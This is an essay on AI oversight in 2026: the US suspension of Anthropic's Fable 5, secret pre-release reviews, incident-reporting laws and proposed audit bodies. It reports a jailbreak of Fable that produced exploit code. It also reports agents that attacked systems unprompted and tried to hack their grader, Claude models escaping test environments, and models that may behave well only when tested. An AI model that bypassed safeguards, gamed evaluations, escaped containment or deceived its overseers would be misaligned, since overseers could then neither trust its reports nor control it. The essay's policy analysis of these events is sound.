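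The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking it. Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that would allow compulsory licensing, and expects courts would quickly block a permit scheme that lacked such statutory authority.

A voluntary scheme can also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, and that the review could be too short to find the risks.

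### How Anthropic lost and regained two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

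The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), the officials who heard about this had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

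The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the weakness was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said officials issued an order only after Anthropic had refused their request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

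Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested at least eight other models, including some much weaker, and that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government does not appear to have published a test of its own.

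The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic said the letter did not explain the specific security concern, so the company had to work out for itself what to fix.

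### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on two parts of export-control law. One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gave some support for that concern, but says that restricting every foreign person worldwide on that ground was unprecedented.

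It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that providing remote access to cloud software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

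The government could reply in two ways. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the first, that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But the rules do not treat a potential transfer of technology as a release. Rozenshtein suggests the second, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. That could justify controls on dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the whole model. He still considers the government's legal authority plausible, so a court might have upheld at least part of the order.

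Anthropic could have applied to Commerce for a licence or sued, but it complied with the order and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the main law on judicial review of federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose employees in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, much sooner than a court would normally decide such a case.

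On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, but his letter did not cover Fable. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models, help from its staff and rapid warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

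Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. Sexton complains that the government never explained what had made the model safe. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why everyone had to lose access for 18 days, unless officials knew something about the technique that they have not disclosed.

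### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release them publicly but held back at the government's request. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, but called it the best way to reach a wider release. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* notes that GPT-5.6 became publicly available on 9 July, weeks before officials had finished the framework meant to govern such reviews.

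Officials briefed selected companies on the finished framework on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of its details. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, which could make it hard for a company to find out who blocked its model.

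Models with published weights were exempt, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the next day that the administration was considering including them. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters most for these exempt models.

Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Officials also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo.

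| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Export-control law, on a new and disputed reading | None cited publicly | Executive order that disclaims licensing |
| Evidence | Amazon's report on one technique | OpenAI's preview of its models | Classified tests and access to the model |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Officials not named publicly | NSA director chooses the models, and several officials review them |
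| Reasons | Risk of foreign military use, without details | None published by the government | No known duty to publish any |
| What the company could do | Apply for a licence, sue or negotiate | Refuse, and risk an order | Stay out, and risk an order |

### Licensing in practice

The administration says its framework is voluntary, but Conner calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system". He had made the same argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He says no single step created a licensing regime, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. Developers cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

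This is not licensing in the strict sense, because a developer can legally release a model without a review. Anthropic released Fable a week after Trump signed the order, apparently without needing permission. But Sacks's account supports Conner. If officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and ordered it off the market when it refused, then complying with a later request from the same officials was hardly voluntary. OpenAI received such a request within two weeks. Axios then reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for its broad launch.

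Critics of AI regulation have made the same complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as a preapproval regime that developers cannot really refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the secret arrangement could be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

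Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to giving one president sole and secret control. In his hypothetical examples, officials let the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee use a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested releases its own.

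Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the administration treated Anthropic unfairly, though the evidence of inconsistent treatment is clearer than the evidence of retaliation. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But OpenAI also had to delay its public launch, and Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks.

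Executive discretion lets officials react to a new danger in hours, and developers cannot design a model to fall just below a threshold they have never seen. But these advantages don't require keeping the whole procedure secret. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Developers could likewise know which abilities trigger a review without seeing the test questions.

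### What a judge might have changed

If Commerce had needed a judge's approval under rules like Britain's, Lutnick could still have acted on Friday evening because the case was urgent, but the judge would have had to decide within three working days, by Wednesday 17 June. If the judge had refused, the models could have returned about two weeks earlier. An emergency procedure suits this kind of order fairly well because a company can switch a model back on if the government was wrong, although customers still lose access in the meantime.

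The judge would have needed a written account of the danger and of the legal test. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with questions close to those a judge might have asked (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military use, whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. A judge could have insisted on answers before approving the order, whereas the members could only request them by 26 June.

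A judge could also have asked whether a narrower order would work. Commerce might have required Anthropic to block Amazon's technique, or restricted access only from the countries named in the rule. It could have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused to fix the problem, the case for a broad order would have been stronger. The judge would have needed to see the messages between them, because the two public accounts do not establish whether Anthropic refused.

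This judge would have had more sources than a British judge usually gets. Amazon had written the report, CAISI had tested the safeguards and Anthropic could reply. The judge could have ordered CAISI to run the same requests through several other models. If those models all gave the same answers, Commerce would have had to explain why it was restricting only Anthropic's.

A written test would still have to say how much danger justifies an order. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a technique for getting round safeguards on four points:

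- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

If, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. Companies should not set the standard for judging their own products, but a regulator could adapt the scale and publish the score at which it would act. A judge could then check whether the regulator had followed its own rule.

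De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its basis. The review would have to end in one of a few outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay to gather more evidence, with written reasons for each. The deadline would stop officials from holding a model back by doing nothing, but it could also let a dangerous model out because the testers were short of staff. That is a real worry because CAISI's budget is only $15 million. Allowing a judge to grant one short extension, for a stated reason, would reduce both risks.

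### Protection against leniency

A judge who reviews only orders to restrict models protects developers from arbitrary refusals but does little to protect the public when officials approve a model arbitrarily. If a model is lawful to release unless the government objects, officials can favour a company by not objecting, which leaves no decision for a judge to review. If Fable was too dangerous for the public, other models that could do the same things probably were too, yet nobody had to explain why they stayed available.

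For a judge to catch leniency, the law would have to make every clearance a formal decision that needs judicial approval. Both the lifting of the controls on 30 June and the clearance of GPT-5.6 would then have gone before a judge. Because the company and the government agreed by then, someone in the role Jason Beer had in the Apple case would have had to argue the other side.

Officials could also bypass the judge by making informal requests. OpenAI accepted the restriction on GPT-5.6, so there was no order to review. Companies that depend on government goodwill will probably keep accepting such requests even if a judge must approve formal orders. A law could require officials to record every request to delay or restrict a model, and to seek a judge's approval if the restriction lasts more than a few days, even if the company agrees.

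### Delay, leaks and deference

Requiring a judge's approval would delay releases further. The limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and a judge learning about the new model could easily have added another week. Security teams outside the trusted group would have waited longer to use it. When officials want to restrict a model, the emergency procedure avoids most of the delay by letting them act first and ask the judge later. This would not work for a developer waiting for clearance, because releasing the model before the judge reviewed it would defeat the purpose of the review.

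Judicial review would also let more people see sensitive documents, some of which might explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service already worries that storing details of advanced models in federal systems will attract attackers. But the surveillance court has handled secret evidence for decades, and the executive branch did not keep its own documents secret in 2026. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days after he sent it, and Axios had details of the framework on the day officials presented it to companies. Adding one judge and a small cleared staff would probably increase the risk only slightly.

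The more serious objection is that courts usually defer to the executive on national security. They are reluctant to question predictions such as the claim that Chinese military intelligence might use a model. A judge asked on 12 June might well have left the order in place while waiting for better evidence. If the judge had then approved it on little evidence, Anthropic could have been worse off, because the government would have cited that approval in any later lawsuit.

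But judges are much more confident interpreting statutes. Whether using a model over the internet is an export is an ordinary legal question, and a judge could have answered it without reassessing the intelligence. Congress could make more of the dispute reviewable by writing into the law specific conditions that even a deferential judge could check, such as requiring officials to test comparable models and give the developer the evidence in writing.

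## Proposed and existing audit bodies for frontier AI

A judge reviewing the June order against Anthropic would have needed someone independent to test the models and report the results. Several bodies already test frontier AI, but none has both IPCO's legal right to see documents and its regular visits. The European Union's AI Office has wide powers but has barely had time to use them. British and American government testers see only what developers agree to show them, and private auditors need contracts that developers can refuse to sign. Most of the proposals from 2026 would give an AI audit body more of IPCO's powers, and one would require the government to go to court within three days to keep a model switched off.

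### Public bodies that test models now

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are strictest for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and it can ask for the source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

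The AI Office has broader power to impose fines than the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who can fine only for certain unlawful interceptions. But the office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, and a disputed investigation would probably take much longer than four months to end in a fine. The office is also less independent than IPCO, because it is part of the European Commission, which wants Europe to build more AI. The Act applies mainly once a developer puts a model on the European market, so it largely doesn't cover a model that an American company trains and uses only internally. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice only after the office has made its decision, whereas the double lock involves a judge beforehand.

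Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has no power to demand a model, inspect a developer or stop a release. Neither does CAISI, the American testing body that examined Fable's safeguards. Both rely on agreements with developers. These can work quite well, since engineers may explain more to a tester they trust than to an investigator. Most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary customer has, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few projects with government institutes have tried deeper access, including to internal documents and to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

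If an institute relies on a developer's consent, the developer could respond to a harsh finding by giving it less time with the next model, or a less complete version. IPCO does not face this risk with MI5, which must let the inspectors in regardless of their previous findings.

Money also limits what the American institute can do. Testing a frontier model takes expensive computing and people whom developers also want to hire. CAISI's $15 million budget is comparable to IPCO's £15.3 million, though CAISI has far fewer organisations to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of frontier developers at about five. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

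### Reporting incidents

Developers already have some duties to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check what the companies say about those practices. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

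| Rules | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
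| UK surveillance errors, for comparison | 10 working days after establishing that an error occurred |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's law covers four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
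- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

None of these depends on the developer having broken a rule, so they avoid the gap in the British definition that may have left out GCHQ's faulty method for finding suspects. But the first three apply only after somebody has been harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, a developer following the EU code would have five days to report the theft, while California's law would not require a report.

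Near misses can easily fall outside such a definition. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has an interest in how people see a competitor's failure, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident, so California's loss-of-control category would not apply. The deception category might, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and on what the test was for.

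The companies have disclosed several such cases anyway. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. These disclosures are encouraging, but a company under more commercial pressure might not disclose the next incident.

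An AI law could usefully borrow Britain's distinction between relevant and serious errors. It could require developers to report every theft of weights and every unauthorised intrusion by a model, and reserve the 24-hour deadline for incidents that endanger people.

These deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred. A developer that called an incident an "anomaly under investigation" could delay its report, much as MI5 did with its "red" risk. An inspector would have to read the company's internal discussion to find out when it knew about the incident.

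### What a private auditor sees

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) sums up its founding idea as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing "effective and universal", so it is closer to a standard-setter than an inspectorate.

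Its main contribution so far is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed so that readers know how much an audit can prove.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | One AI system, through the interface that customers' software uses but in several versions and settings, plus limited internal information about it |
| 2 | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, extensive internal documents, some continuous monitoring, and interviews with staff in several departments |
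| 3 | Years | The system's full inner workings, more monitoring, and anything else the auditor is concerned about |
| 4 | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and management, fully enough to detect active deception |

Level 1 is the highest level reached today. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report as an early example. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models, and the report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage their users or developer. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

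Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. IPCO's inspections would fall around levels 2 and 3, since inspectors interview staff, read internal files and choose what to look at. Even so, MI5 persuaded them to drop a correct finding about Agent X. So the kind of audit that might reliably detect a developer lying about its safety tests does not exist yet. An AI law could require level 2 now, but a judge should not treat a clean result as proof that the company was honest.

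In an interview with Lawfare, Brundage called part of this difficulty the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A developer could do something similar, or a model might behave well because it had worked out that it was being tested.

Even an honest developer can pass an audit that gives the wrong impression of its risks. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

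- The auditor examines the company's main public model and misses a riskier one that engineers use internally.
- The company changes something after the audit, such as a filter or the tools a model may use, so the result no longer fits what customers have.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may carry one out when software breaks it into harmless-looking steps.
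- The public service is well protected but the weights are not, and a thief can run a stolen model without any of the safeguards.

The paper therefore recommends that auditors assess the whole company. This supports combining inspection with permits, because a permit for one model covers only the first part of each of these problems. The paper also recommends that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. Permits could include the same clause, so that a developer that gave a model new tools would have to return to the regulator. Britain's interception warrants are less strict, since an agency can add a new email address on its own.

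Accounting for computing hardware would be a useful check that IPCO lacks. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 100 units of computing in a quarter, but its records of training, research and customer use account for only 80. The other 20 may reflect idle machines, poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run. An auditor with the cloud company's bills would know to ask about the gap.

### Who should employ the auditors

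Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing and governments to set the standards and supervise. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to keep up with the industry. They also don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI, and the secret American framework of 2026 has made that concern more persuasive. Financial auditing already combines private auditors with public supervision. Private firms check companies' accounts, and since the Enron scandal an American public body has inspected the firms that audit listed companies.

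A good reply from the Institute for Security and Technology is that private assessors would have to build an industry from scratch to examine about five developers. A government team could be faster and more independent. The case for private assessors would be stronger if dozens of companies were building frontier models.

Congress has considered a mixed version, in which the government licenses private firms called independent verification organisations. A draft of the Great American AI Act that appeared on 4 June would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

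Two of the people behind that draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Under it, a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton points out that neither text requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. The system would therefore have an equivalent of IPCO's inspectors but not of its judges, and the first lock, the minister's decision, would operate only in emergencies.

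President Trump prefers companies to arrange their own checks. On 29 September he signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports on the other three layers. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The auditor reports to the company's board, so a government or a judge might never see a bad result.

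### Proposals for stronger public powers

In a proposal for the think tank Third Way, Sexton argues that developers should need a favourable review before releasing a frontier model. Either CAISI or licensed verification organisations could conduct the review, and he sees drawbacks in both. A government agency might be slow, as the Food and Drug Administration was in approving a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans had used for years, and a president could interfere with it. Private firms would find it harder to get access to classified intelligence about threats. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible, and he wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first. His proposal would create a proper first lock, since each release would need approval, but it does not include a second.

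*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that senior federal officials be able to order a developer to halt the training, internal use or release of a model, or to recall one already in use. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse after a fixed period if the court had not ruled. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

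Under ARI's plan, Commerce would have had until 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June to go to court over its June order against Anthropic. The plan resembles Britain's urgent warrants, but unlike the double lock, it would require the government to show a judge evidence of the harm itself. This test is still fairly deferential, since American courts often read "substantial evidence" as no more than a reasonable person would accept. The plan has no equivalent check for cases where the government is too lenient.

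Much of the rest of ARI's plan concerns inspection. The government would set minimum safety standards, and each developer would have to publish a safety framework that met them. A standing team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors of the largest banks, would check both whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might later help with the first check, but only the government could do the second. IPCO has less need for this distinction because it enforces rules already set by Parliament and the official codes.

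Examiners would also have to report any imminent danger that neither the standards nor the framework covered. Each quarter, developers would disclose how much of their AI research they had automated, and they would report any major change within four business days. ARI singles out automated research because it could make models improve faster than regulators revise their standards. No company would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure. This rule fits IPCO's experience that a rising error count can mean better detection.

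*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes applying such rules to any developer that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI research, for example $1 billion a year, instead of to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. A threshold based on training computing would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it spent more time reasoning before it answered.

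A rule could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities. The paper mentions possible duties such as outside audits and inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants, but endorses neither. Its approach suits an inspectorate better than a permit system, because a judge would still need to know which training run or release required approval.

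On 30 November, Amodei published a plan that goes further than most. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its main elements:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
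- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A developer might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast the industry's models improve.

A power to block training runs would let a double lock apply at the earliest possible point. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary and secret ones. That is a sensible aim after what happened to Fable, but an administrative process can leave the whole decision with the executive. Requiring a judge's approval as well would complete the double lock.

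Anthropic has already done some of this voluntarily. It offered outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators have started work. The company also waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving later ones, and it moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

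Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill for AI "speed limits".

### Would these rules entrench the largest developers?

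*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. The charge here is that a large company is asking for rules that it can afford but its smaller competitors cannot. If a full audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up earning $50 million.

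The usual reply is to exempt start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold exempts small companies and lets regulators focus on the few companies that matter most. ARI would cover only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At either threshold, an audit costs little compared with what the company already spends on chips.

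This answers the objection for most start-ups, but less well for a company about to catch up with the leaders. Suppose it raises $1.2 billion to train its first frontier model. It can afford the audit, but it has nothing to sell while it waits for a permit, whereas an established developer can keep selling last year's model. A firm deadline for the regulator's decision would help it more than a higher threshold would.

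Amodei's waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably hold back the leading company and give the others time to catch up. A limit on how fast the whole industry improves could instead protect the leader, if it kept companies in roughly their current order.

Some critics think the plans are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum and that following it should not shield a company from lawsuits. A spending threshold can also miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that cheaper models might one day help people make biological weapons, and say they have no very good answer for regulating the companies that build such models.

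### How they compare with IPCO

| | IPCO | EU AI Office | UK and US institutes | Private auditors today | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access | Can compel documents and access to systems | Can compel documents and evaluate models | None, only agreements | None, only contracts | Federal examiners test models and inspect safety practices |
| Power to stop an activity | Its judges can refuse warrants | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe | None | None | Emergency order that needs a court's support to last |
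| Routine inspection | 393 inspections in 2024 | The AI Act sets no programme of visits | Tests of some models before release | Mostly one-off assessments | Continuous, by a standing team |
| Error reporting | Agencies must report within ten working days | Developers must report serious incidents | No duty to report to them | No duty to report to them | Prompt incident reports and quarterly filings |
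| Funding | Home Office | EU budget | Government budgets | Varies, and sometimes the developer pays | Government, with developers' fees for any private examiners |
| Publication | Annual report, from which the Prime Minister can withhold parts | Must protect trade secrets | Some results, though officials told CAISI to stop in June 2026 | Developers have a lot of influence | Safety frameworks and an annual summary |

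Of the existing bodies, the AI Office is closest to IPCO in law, but it has no equivalent of IPCO's prior approval by a judge. ARI's plan would match or exceed IPCO on inspection. The court it proposes would have less to do than the Judicial Commissioners because it would hear only emergency cases, so a developer could routinely train and release models without going before a judge.

IPCO's judges and inspectors also work in one organisation, which made Fulford's threat to withhold warrants from MI5 credible. The American proposals do not link inspection to approval in this way. Under the FRONTIER Act, the private firm that finds a danger can only report it, and the Commerce Secretary can decide to do nothing. ARI's examiners could start the process that leads to an emergency order, but a routine finding of poor record-keeping would not put the developer's next release at risk unless the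 safety framework provided for that.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see more than IPCO's inspectors, who visit MI5 nine times a year and see selected files. An evaluator with an employee's access can read engineers' messages about a failed test on the day it fails, but may also become friends with the people being checked. Amodei cites bank supervisors as the precedent. Bank supervisors have legal authority, while the evaluators at Anthropic are there at the company's invitation. Amodei proposes requiring such access by law, which would prevent the company from withdrawing it.

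### Evidence of capture in AI auditing

AI auditors can be captured in the same general ways as IPCO, but they are more exposed to several of them. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Their contracts are usually confidential, and developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public may read. Some developers mention outside evaluators without naming them, so outsiders cannot ask those evaluators what they found.

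Amodei has said of Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He gave this as a reason for bringing in evaluators, but an evaluator would not solve the problem if its contract let the company approve the final text.

Failures in other industries show what can happen when the audited company pays its auditor. The paper's examples include the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors earned most of their revenue from a few large clients, and Boeing's 737 MAX, where the company certified too much of its own work. These examples suggest a risk for AI auditing, and the paper's account of current practice shows that AI evaluators have reasons to be lenient, but it does not document a case in which one softened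 a finding to keep a client.

AVERI accepts free use of developers' models but no money from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that by its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. One donor is the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if audits became common, because insurers need them to price the risk. This donation gives AVERI a reason to favour more auditing, but not to be lenient with any particular developer.

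The field is also very small. METR staff helped write the AVERI paper, which lists METR's review of Anthropic as one of the first level 1 audits, and Amodei names METR as the kind of group that should work inside the companies. METR may well be the best choice, but a regulator that wanted a second opinion on its work would have few other groups to ask.

People move between developers and the groups that want to regulate them. Brundage went from OpenAI to AVERI. Dean Ball, who wrote the Carnegie paper with Ramakrishnan and contributed to AVERI's, has since worked at the White House and now works at OpenAI. According to the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show that a developer is a likely next employer for the experts an inspectorate would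 want to hire, though they do not suggest anything improper, and the people involved mostly research policy and do not audit companies.

Under Anthropic's June framework, each developer would hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's tests and risk reports. However, hiring an evaluator creates a financial tie unless someone other than the developer handles the money.

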